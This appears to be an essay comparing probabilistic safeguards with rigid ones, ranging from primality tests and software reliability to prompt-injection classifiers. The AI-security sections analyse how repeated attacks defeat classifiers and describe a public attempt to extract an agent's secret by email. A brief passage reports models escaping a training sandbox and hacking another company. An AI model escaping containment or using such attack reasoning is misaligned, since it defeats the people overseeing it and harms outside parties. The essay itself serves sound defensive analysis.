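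### A failure rate that follows from a theorem

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on prime numbers hundreds of digits long. Trying every possible factor of such a number would take far too long, so software usually relies on a probabilistic check, the Miller–Rabin test. To test an odd number n, the computer halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d. It picks a random number below n, raises it to the power d and takes the remainder after division by n. It then squares the result repeatedly, once for every halving after the first, taking the remainder each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n can't be prime.

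To test 15, for example, the computer halves 14 to get 7, which is odd. If it randomly picks 2, it calculates 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. A prime would have left 1 or 14, so the computer has shown that 15 is not prime without finding a factor. Only a pick of 1 or 14 would have let 15 pass.

Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that, for any composite (non-prime) number, at least three-quarters of the possible picks expose it. The number 9 reaches this limit, since 2 of its 8 possible picks fail to expose it. A composite number therefore has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing one round, and at most a 1 in 4^k chance of passing k rounds. For 40 rounds that is 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10²⁴. A computer that had tested a million composite numbers every second since the Big Bang, with 40 rounds for each, would probably not have passed any.

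That figure is the chance that a composite number passes the test, but the user wants to know the chance that a number which passed is composite. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) shows that this also depends on how likely the number was to be prime beforehand. Only about 1 in 710 numbers of 1,024 bits (309 digits) is prime. For a number picked at random from that range, this low base rate raises the chance of error to at most about 1 in 1.7 × 10²¹, which is still negligible.

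The bound holds for every composite number, even one chosen to be difficult, because the randomness comes from the computer's picks and not from the number. The rounds are independent because the computer picks again at random each time. A classifier has neither advantage. Its miss rate depends on which attacks arrive, and if it always gives the same input the same score, an attack it misses once will also get through on 40 repeats.

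The bound holds only if the software is correct and nobody can predict the picks, but a rigid version has assumptions too. Gary Miller's original test of 1976 involved no chance, but its correctness depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Rabin's random version needed no unproved conjecture, so in 1980 the probabilistic test had the firmer foundation.

### Does a passed test count as proof?

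Mathematicians generally refuse to accept such a test as proof that a number is prime. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in a 1997 article that they have no good reason to refuse, at least if the aim is to know what is true. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he added that results confirmed this way ought to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

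Easwaran reports Fallis's argument that certainty doesn't separate ordinary proofs from probabilistic ones, because ordinary proofs can be wrong. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra, took dozens of people around 10,000 pages and almost certainly contained some invalid steps. Mathematicians also accept proofs with steps missing, so the difference can't be that an ordinary proof is certain if nobody made a mistake, whereas a probabilistic one can still fail through bad luck. Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem with only a sketch of a crucial part, and decades passed before anyone published a full proof.

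Easwaran grants all of this and defends the mathematicians on other grounds. An ordinary proof is "transferable", meaning an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps. A reader of a Miller–Rabin record can check the arithmetic but can't see whether the picks were random. Someone who wanted to pass 9 off as a prime could publish two rounds with the picks 1 and 8, and every calculation would be correct. Easwaran considers this a defect for a community that shares results, but not for a person who ran the test and is deciding what to believe.

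*Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions* raises a different objection. If someone can know that a number is prime because it passed the test, then the holder of a lottery ticket should be able to know from the odds alone that it will lose, and most philosophers who study knowledge deny that. Easwaran had already pointed out that the odds of a lottery are the same whether or not the ticket wins, while the result of a primality test depends on whether the number is prime. The test is more like the attendant's log in the bus case than the blue company's share of the traffic.

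None of these arguments is a reason to avoid the test, since anyone who doubts a result can run 40 new rounds. Transferability does help explain the appeal of rigid safeguards, though. A colleague can see what a list of permitted commands allows by reading it, but has to either trust a classifier's reported miss rate or repeat the tests.

### Identifying data by its hash

Software engineers had a similar dispute. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, its hash. Some programs compare only the hashes of two files and treat the files as identical if the hashes match. To compare a 20-megabyte file with one on a distant machine, such a program sends about 20 bytes. Two different files can have the same hash, which is called a collision, so the method could in principle mistake one file for another.

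The chance of an accidental collision is easy to bound if the hash function scatters files as randomly as its designers intend. Among n different blocks of data there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^b chance of sharing a hash of b bits. So:

chance of any collision ≤ n² / 2^(b+1)

With 2⁵⁰ blocks (about a million billion) and a 256-bit hash, the upper bound on the probability of a collision is 2¹⁰⁰/2²⁵⁷, or 2⁻¹⁵⁷. With SHA-1, an older hash function that produces 160 bits, it is 2⁻⁶¹, about 1 in 2.3 billion billion.

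Henson (2003), in *An Analysis of Compare-by-hash*, argued that compare-by-hash was riskier than its users believed. Users defended it by pointing out that many kinds of hardware error are far more likely than a collision. Black (2006), in *Compare-by-Hash*, sided with the users. Henson had objected that real files are not random, so their hashes might not be either. Black replied that a good hash function gives unrelated hashes even to very similar files. Henson also expected any popular hash function to be broken within a few years. Black thought this was exaggerated, and asked whether the threat was accidental collisions or an intelligent attacker. Black considered even MD4 adequate against accidental collisions when synchronising files, although people could by then find MD4 collisions by hand.

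Engineers also argued about it on mailing lists, and some of them reasoned as the certainty effect predicts. In 2004 a contributor to a FreeBSD list objected to using the method for password files because a longer hash would never reduce the chance of a mistake to zero. Andersen (2004), in *compare-by-hash*, answered that disk errors, undetected network errors and memory faults caused by gamma rays were all much more likely: "You're worried about the wrong thing." Git, a system for tracking changes to source code, identifies its contents by SHA-1 hashes. Writing to its developers in *Val Henson's critique of hash-based content storage systems*, Anvin (2005) called Henson's paper a classic example of how many people don't understand probability. Many engineers, then, are comfortable with a probabilistic method when they can derive its failure rate.

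In the same thread, Welinder (2005) pointed out that Henson had used the wrong formula, which gives the chance that one particular block collides with any other, rather than the chance that any two blocks collide. For 2⁵⁰ blocks and SHA-1, the wrong formula gives about 2⁻¹¹⁰ and the right one about 2⁻⁶¹, so Henson, though sceptical of the method, had understated its risk.

Anvin did accept one of Henson's criticisms, that nobody could be sure how long a hash function would remain sound. Part of that worry proved right in 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI deliberately produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. The chance of an accidental collision was as tiny as before, but the formula for it had never covered deliberate attempts to find one. Rabin's bound follows from a theorem about all composite numbers, whereas no comparable theorem shows that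 SHA-1 behaves like a random function. Its tiny failure rate depended on assuming that it does.

### What a clean test record supports

Most safeguards have no theorem behind them, and their owners have to test them. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

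(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. By this rule, an auditor needs about 300 test attacks without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%.

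| Failure rate to support | Failure-free trials | Time at one trial a second | Time if each trial is an hour of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 342,000 years |

The bottom row matters because one failure in a billion hours is the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined ways around the long testing such targets require. It used a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester could expect to wait over a million years to see one failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

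Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real program, whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take more than 300,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Its average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years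 of running.

Engineers could also ask separate teams to write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but they actually do so once in 10,000, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

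Testing can't justify the assumption of independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t hours without failing should give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours. By the same reasoning, after 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving a further billion is about one in a million. Anyone who is confident after such a test that the system will survive a billion more hours must have been nearly as confident before the test began.

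These results justify great scepticism about claims of one failure in a billion hours, but not about a claim that a classifier misses 1% of attacks, which a team can check in an afternoon if it has a few thousand suitable attacks. Butler and Finelli accept that testing works even for very low rates when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run them quickly. If a system has to act once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. This approach doesn't work for flight-control software, because it processes ten or more inputs every second of a flight.

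### How aviation approves software

Aviation regulators handle the problem by not asking for a software failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours excludes software faults, and nobody can show by testing that a program meets that rate. The target itself is reasonable. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) recounts one way to arrive at it. A fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 10 million hours over its life. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, and none is supposed to happen in that time, each can have a rate of only about one in a billion hours.

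Aviation regulators judge software by how carefully a company developed it, and they don't require anyone to state its probability of failure. The DO-178B guidelines and their successor, DO-178C, sort software into levels according to how bad a failure would be. At the highest level, developers must, among other things, trace every requirement through to the code, have independent people check much of the work, and test each decision in the program very thoroughly. Approval means that the developers did all this.

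One of the most safety-conscious branches of engineering therefore relies on evidence about the development process, rather than a measured failure rate or a guarantee. The link from process to reliability is surprisingly hard to establish. If a development method has succeeded in all ten attempts so far, and one starts with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next attempt will also succeed, which is far from near-certainty. The method's record in service is a better argument for it. Littlewood and Rushby think long experience supports using such software where failures must be extremely rare. They suggest that the process provides evidence that a program has no serious faults at all, which is easier to believe than that it has some but they cause a failure only once in a billion hours.

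A team that merely follows a process standard may also miss a chance to reduce risk that it would have found by quantifying reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though not in all. Standards have to cover all cases, so they are unlikely to require quantification.

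### From the test to the world

A failure rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody at the time knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

Suppose a classifier misses 0.5% of ordinary attacks and 20% of unusual ones. If 5% of the attacks in the test are unusual, its overall miss rate is about 1.5%. If 30% are unusual once it is in use, the miss rate is about 6.4%, although the classifier hasn't changed. The mix can change without anyone intending it, but an attacker who learns which attacks get through can also change it deliberately.

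Trials also provide less evidence when they resemble each other. A team might write 30 attacks, produce 100 variants of each and find that the classifier stops all 3,000. If the classifier treats all the variants of an attack alike, the team has effectively run only 30 trials, and the rule of three supports a miss rate below 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support. The count also omits any failure that the testers don't recognise, such as a dangerous command they mistake for a harmless one.

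A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, and Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to rule this out is to run the repaired system for a long time. A retrained classifier likewise needs new tests, because the earlier version's results show little about what retraining may have broken.

These problems are not limited to classifiers or weak testing programmes. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses that conclude accidents are sufficiently improbable are often wrong, and does not attribute the errors to bad intent.

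### A complex safeguard paired with a simple one

Engineers who need a lower failure rate than they can measure can also combine two very different systems. Littlewood had worked on the difficulties of assessing the shutdown system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to call that much software faultless, so it was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

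Multiplying the two failure rates would be a mistake for the same reason as with the three versions of a program: a demand that defeats one system is probably a hard one. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by asking how likely the backup is to be imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

1. If the backup is perfect, the reactor always shuts down.
2. If the backup is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main system does.
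3. Both systems can then fail only if the main system fails on this demand and the backup is imperfect.
4. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fact about its whole design, settled before the demand arises. If the two probabilities are known, a failure of the main system on one demand doesn't alter the chance of it.
5. The chance that both fail is therefore at most the main system's failure rate times the probability that the backup is imperfect.

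If the main system fails 1 time in 1,000 and the simple second system has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the pair's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Testing the pair directly to that level would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Supporting the main system's 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000, and careful study of the simple system's design replaces the rest.

The 1 in 100 is the weak point because it expresses the assessors' confidence and can't come from counting failures. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience in setting such figures. Assessors may also doubt both systems for the same reason, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate allowance of 1 in 100,000 for such shared causes, which doubles the total to about 2 in 100,000. If the two systems' figures both improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in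 100 million, but the allowance would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, continues this work for a backup that is "quasi-perfect".

The result favours pairing a complex safeguard with one simple enough for people to check completely. Two complex classifiers don't qualify, because both certainly miss something. Many rigid rules don't qualify either. For example, a list that stops 6 out of 10 dangerous commands is known to be imperfect, so the bound is no lower than the classifier's own miss rate. The list may still help, but measuring how much requires testing it together with the classifier.

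A rule qualifies if it might cover all of a narrower danger. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of an AI agent's fraudulent purchases over $500, and a spending cap is meant to block every purchase over $500. If there is a 1% chance that the cap has a flaw, at most 0.1% of those frauds should get through, unless a shared cause makes both safeguards fail. Only the classifier protects against smaller frauds, such as a $90 purchase. Aircraft guidelines already allow something similar. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a system that needs the highest level of assurance can consist of a main program developed to a middle level and a monitor developed to the highest.

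A second safeguard that can act on its own can also raise false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if it only turns on a warning light, but more if it shuts down something people need.

### What a proof leaves out

Formal proof can raise the odds that a simple safeguard is perfect, but Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. Bridge builders have the same problem with their calculations and compensate by adding extra strength. Software has no obvious equivalent, because it fails more often from unexpected combinations of events than from excessive measurable load. Proof tools have improved enormously since 1993, but this gap remains. The file-compression program that AI agents proved correct still relied on supporting software that had a bug.

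Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents in which the specification was at fault. In one, in February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on the way from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer in charge was sending the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a fuel computer was healthy, and the backup warning depended on the same judgement.

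The other incident happened in May 1997, when the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on their Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible and therefore a sign of faulty data. The plane really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor had done exactly what its designers specified, so a valid proof that it met its specification would not have kept the displays on.

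## When does an attacker make the discount rational?

An attacker studies a safeguard and chooses actions to defeat it, whereas nobody was trying to starve the Airbus's engines or blank Flight 903's displays. After a failed attempt, an attacker can adjust and try again, so a safeguard with a miss rate that would be excellent against accidents may give little protection against attacks. This is the strongest argument for discounting probabilistic safeguards, and it doesn't depend on any bias.

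### "A failing grade"

The best-known version comes from Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022. That September, in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) objected to using AI to catch malicious instructions aimed at AI. ArnoldIT's *Let Technology Solve the Problem* (2022) quotes the core of the argument: "If there is a 1% gap in your protection they will find it". Willison has since shortened this to "99% is a failing grade". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he also gives a failing grade to products advertised as catching 95% of attacks.

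The arithmetic is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through in 100 free attempts and a 99% chance in 459. If the safeguard catches only 95% of attempts, 90 are enough for a 99% chance. Cutting p to 0.1% raises the number needed from 459 to 4,603, which delays but doesn't stop an attacker with unlimited free attempts.

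Delaying an attacker also helps less than it used to. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that AI agents now automate attacks at "machine speed and global scale", and defenders can no longer count on having time to patch a known weakness.

People often reply to Willison that no security fix works 100% of the time. Willison (2025) answers with the example of SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a user as part of a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the text separate from the command. Willison argues that a programmer who uses them is fully protected against that attack, and that one who makes a mistake can fix it and be fully protected again.

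This guarantee covers one class of attack and assumes that programmers apply the method everywhere. A company with thousands of queries has probably missed a few, so its real miss rate isn't zero. But someone can find each of those mistakes and fix it permanently. Nobody has a comparable fix for a language model, which receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text.

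### Victorian engineers

*Why AI coders need to start thinking like mechanical engineers* (*The Economist*, 2025) drew a different lesson from the same weakness. Victorian engineers couldn't trust the quality of their iron, so they built bridges stronger than their calculations required. The magazine wanted AI engineers to do the same and accept "safety margins, risk tolerance and error rates". They could use a more powerful model than a task needs, limit how many queries a model takes from outside sources, or avoid giving it full access to a company's secrets.

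Willison mostly agreed with the *Economist* article that building on language models resembles physical engineering, with its tolerances and redundancy. But he thought the approach was wrong for security because an attacker, unlike a flaw in iron, will look for the 1% that gets through.

His own remedy is to remove one part of what he calls the lethal trifecta: an agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted material and its ability to communicate with the outside world. He holds that this is the only reliable way to prevent data theft, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove.

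The two positions are closer than the exchange suggests, because one of the magazine's proposals, withholding secrets, is a rigid control much like Willison's own. It limits the damage whatever p and n are. A more powerful model lowers p, which helps least when attempts are free. A limit on queries lowers n, provided that the attacker can't spread the attempts over many accounts. At p = 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 4.9% with five attempts, compared with 63% with 100.

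Whether a margin against random weakness also works against an attacker remains in dispute. Even a better classifier may have a weakness that an attacker can look for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view to Willison's. It describes hardening a single model as useful but often insufficient, and calls for research on the security of the whole system around it.

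### What a blocked attempt costs the attacker

Willison's argument is at its strongest when attempts are free, unlimited and independent. A burglar who sets off an alarm rarely gets 99 more tries. Let d be the chance that a blocked attempt leads to eviction, meaning that the defender closes the attacker's account or otherwise ends the attack. Each attempt then has three possible results: success, with probability p; eviction, with probability (1 − p)d; or another attempt. Only the first two end the contest, so:

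overall chance of success = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance of eviction after a blocked attempt | Overall success if p = 1% | Overall success if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Even a modest chance of eviction greatly reduces the attacker's overall chance of success, and it makes a better classifier worth having. If attempts carry no risk of eviction, cutting p to a tenth only delays the attacker, but when d is 10%, the same cut reduces the overall chance of success to about a ninth of what it was.

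But eviction protects the system only if the attacker can't easily return with a new account. An attacker who can open ten accounts, each with a 9.2% chance of success, has a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. If each account costs $50, one success costs about $545 on average, which will deter someone hoping to steal $100 but not someone hoping to steal $1 million.

Innocent customers can be evicted too. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions and a tenth of flags lead to eviction, a customer who takes 1,000 harmless actions has a 39% chance of losing the account. A company may have to keep d low, or pay people to review the flags first.

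If attempts aren't independent, repeated attacks can be either less or more effective than independence would predict. Suppose 1 attacker in 100 has a method that always works and the other 99 have methods that never do. The average success rate is 1%, and only 1% of attackers ever get through, however many times they all try. But if an attacker learns from failure, so that the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failed attempt, they have about a 90% chance of getting through within 20 attempts, compared with 18% without learning. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the classifier can learn without risking eviction.

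### Six thousand failed attempts

An informal public experiment shows how hard it is to judge p. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes giving an AI agent an email address, a secret to keep and 15 lines of security instructions. Within three days of a post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, 1,600 senders had written 4,000 emails trying to extract the secret, and none had succeeded. Willison (2026) reported in June that the total had reached 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people, still without a leak.

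If each email had had an independent 1% chance of success, the odds of 6,000 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 10²⁶. By the rule of three, the record supports a success rate below 0.05% per email, or below 0.15% if each person counts as a single trial. The agent was a probabilistic safeguard with no guarantee, and its reliability against these emails was far better than 99%.

That holds only for attempts like these. Irarrázaval notes that most were one-off efforts and that a patient attacker who built up a long exchange would be more dangerous. After a few hundred attacks, the agent also began skipping emails that looked like more of the same, so some later attempts weren't fully tested. Willison accepts that AI companies' training seems to have made such attacks much harder. He still wouldn't use an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed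 attempts don't rule out success by someone more sophisticated.

His caution has statistical support even if no more sophisticated attacker comes along. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning about failure-free hours, someone with no prior opinion should give the agent only even odds of withstanding another 6,000 such emails.

During the experiment, the flood of incoming mail and the agent's rapid requests triggered Google's fraud detection, which wrongly suspended Irarrázaval's account for three days.

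### Gaps that stay in one place

Willison's image of a gap fits a rigid rule better than a probabilistic safeguard. The fixed rule from earlier covers 6 of an agent's 10 dangerous actions, so it misses 40% of accidents if they are spread evenly over the ten. An attacker who has read the rule will choose one of the other four actions and succeed every time.

If a classifier misses each attempt at random with a 10% chance, the same attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and a 65% chance within ten. If each blocked attempt also carries a 10% chance of eviction, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 53%. An informed attacker would rather face the rule, unless the four actions it leaves open are useless to them.

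But a trained classifier isn't random in this way. It tends to give the same input the same verdict, so whoever finds an input that gets through can reuse and share it until engineers retrain the classifier. The 1% it misses is also a fixed gap, though nobody can find it by reading a list. A miss rate measured on ordinary inputs may be a poor guide to how often a deliberate search for that gap will succeed. Similarly, an accidental SHA-1 collision is extremely unlikely, but researchers produced one on purpose.

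Willison's argument also applies only when one successful attack is enough to cause the harm. One attack can steal a customer database, while one junk message does little damage. A filter that stops 99% of 10,000 junk messages lets 100 through, but the user is still far better off, even though the senders are adversaries who never stop trying.

### Guessing a memory layout

Engineers can remove the fixed gap by making a fresh random choice that the attacker has to guess. Address randomisation does this with a program's memory layout. Many attacks that exploit memory bugs work only if the attacker knows where a particular part of the program is, and a wrong guess usually crashes it.

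How much this helps depends on the number of possible layouts and on what happens after a crash. If there are N equally likely layouts and the program restarts with the same one, an attacker who tries them in turn needs about N/2 guesses on average. Drawing a new layout at every restart raises the average only to N. The figures in the table are for a layout that stays the same and an attacker who can make 100 guesses a second.

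| Possible layouts | Average time if nobody notices the crashes | Chance of success if the program stays off after 10 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 (2¹⁶) | 5.5 minutes | 1 in 6,554 |
| 268 million (2²⁸) | 15.5 days | 1 in 27 million |

The smaller number of layouts offers almost no protection on a server that restarts itself and alerts nobody, but quite good protection on one whose owner investigates repeated crashes. Leaving the server off after repeated crashes has a drawback, since an attacker who only wants to stop the service needs just ten wrong guesses. All these figures assume that the layout stays secret. If another bug reveals it, the attacker doesn't have to guess, and the number of layouts no longer matters.

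### Patrols that nobody can predict

With patrols and inspections, a random schedule can beat every fixed one. In an inspection game, an inspector who can't be everywhere faces someone who wants to break a rule without being caught. Suppose the inspector can visit a warehouse on one working day a week. If the visit is always on Monday, a smuggler who knows this can move goods on Tuesday and never get caught. If the inspector picks the day at random, the smuggler has a one-in-five chance of being caught on any working day.

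Even a miss rate of 80% can give the smuggler a reason to stop. If a successful run earns $1,000 and getting caught costs $5,000, the smuggler now loses $200 per run on average (0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $5,000). Choosing a different fixed day wouldn't help once the smuggler had learned it.

*Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020) credits a 1991 paper by Baston and Bostock with connecting such games to patrols. According to *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024), patrolling games assume the worst case, in which the intruder already knows everything about the patrol. In practice, the intruder knows the odds of meeting a guard at each place but not where the guard will be today, so the method doesn't need to be secret. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate doubts about whether this model, in which the attacker observes the odds and then picks the best response, suits every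 case.

ARMOR, the software that schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, replaced a routine that an observer could learn. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) report in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that the airport police used to staff one checkpoint a day, leave it in place all day and move it in a fixed, repeating sequence. The sequence did not account for which roads led to the most important targets.

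ARMOR gives each possible arrangement of checkpoints a value based on the chance of catching an attacker on each road, the damage an attack there would do and the kinds of attacker the police expect. It then calculates the best probability for each arrangement and draws a schedule from those probabilities. Pita, Jain and colleagues illustrate this in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* with two checkpoints and three roads, where road C matters much less than A and B. A likely solution is to guard A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Roads A and B then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time and C has one 30% of the time, so an attacker can't rely on any road being unguarded.

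In the team's calculations, three dog units scheduled by ARMOR scored higher than six assigned to terminals at random with equal odds. But the scores come from the same model of attackers that ARMOR uses to choose its schedules, and the comparison is with another random schedule rather than a fixed one. Taylor and colleagues also describe laboratory tests in which paid volunteers played attackers trying to steal gold guarded by pirates. ARMOR's method did better than equal odds whether the players could observe the defence perfectly, partly or not at all.

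Evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports a significant rise in gun and drug seizures after ARMOR arrived, and says police kept using it for ten years. But a larger budget had also allowed police to run several checkpoints at once, which could explain much of the increase. Pita and colleagues caution that the arrests didn't come from a controlled experiment, and nobody can count the attackers who stayed away. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) considers TRUSTS, used on the Los Angeles Metro, the only system of this family to have been truly evaluated in the field.

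The case for randomising rests mainly on the mathematics, which is solid if the attacker can learn a schedule. But *Continuous Patrolling Games* mentions research in which the guard's best plan, in certain cases, is to stay put until a sensor signals an attack.

Taylor and colleagues start from the premise that no security system can provide 100% protection, which seems to contradict Willison. They differ partly because an airport can't close its roads, whereas a software engineer can often remove an agent's ability to send data out.

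### Detectors as signals

Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, accepts Willison's point about attackers but still supports using detectors. He wrote in June 2025 that people who test AI systems by attacking them can easily get past models that detect prompt injection. In his view, these detectors are about as brittle, and as indispensable, as the other signals that security teams watch, including fixed rules that recognise known malware.

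Saxe argued that engineers should first close any severe risk deterministically, in the application's own logic, and only then add detectors, retraining them regularly on both current attacks and new harmless traffic. A team that relies on a detector to hold off a determined attacker needs a different strategy. As evidence that detectors are brittle, he cited the PI-Bench benchmark, on which their F1 scores fell from 0.82 on familiar attacks to 0.41 on unfamiliar variants. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

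By September, Saxe was arguing that engineers could get control of prompt injection "without any technical miracles". His approach fits the eviction formula. A detector that misses many attempts can still protect a system if its flags lead someone to act before the attacker gets through, and if the attacker already has no way to cause the worst outcome. Using several detectors raises the chance of noticing an attack, but it helps less if the same attempts get past all of them.

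The lack of such signals can weaken a rigid barrier. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Saxe discussed an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The sandbox, which restricts what a program can do, wasn't strict enough, and it seems nobody was monitoring the models. OpenAI had detected earlier escapes and believed it had fixed the problem. Saxe thought better sandboxing and monitoring, both standard practice, would have stopped models of that level.

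### When the discount is right

An engineer is right to treat a safeguard that stops 99% of attacks as removing much less than 99% of the risk when one success does serious and lasting harm and the attacker can easily keep trying. The discount should be larger if the attacker learns from failed attempts. Under these conditions, the required miss rate soon becomes too low to establish by testing. To limit an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts to a 1% overall chance of success, a safeguard must miss no more than about one attempt in a million. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes 3 million test attacks without a miss, and the tests would have to resemble what the attacker does.

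Evicting attackers allows a much higher miss rate. If a tenth of blocked attempts end the attack for good, a miss rate of 0.1% keeps the attacker's overall chance of success at the same 1%, and 3,000 tests without a miss are enough to support that rate. An engineer who can limit attempts, notice failures and make it hard for attackers to return therefore has much less reason to discount the classifier.

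The discount is a reason to prefer a rigid safeguard only if that safeguard closes every route to the harm, as removing an agent's outside connections is meant to do for data theft. If a list has a gap, an attacker who knows about it is certain to succeed. Where closing every route would also defeat the system's purpose, as it would at an airport, the engineer has to compare imperfect safeguards by how much harm would remain after attackers adapted to each one.

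## Why were rules preferred to anomaly detection in computer security?

Since the 1980s, security engineers have compared two imperfect ways to detect intruders. They could write rules describing known attacks, or they could use anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. For decades they relied mostly on rules. Engineers in other fields, such as spam filtering and card payments, also faced adversaries but adopted statistical methods quickly.

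### Learning what is normal

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, set out the general method of anomaly detection in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that anyone exploiting a weakness in a system has to use the system abnormally. Someone with a stolen password may log in at odd hours, and an employee leaking documents may send them to a printer they don't normally use.

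In Denning's model, the computer keeps an audit record of who did what to which file and when. A program uses these records to build a profile of each user's habits, such as how often they log in and how much they print. It then compares new activity with the profile and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

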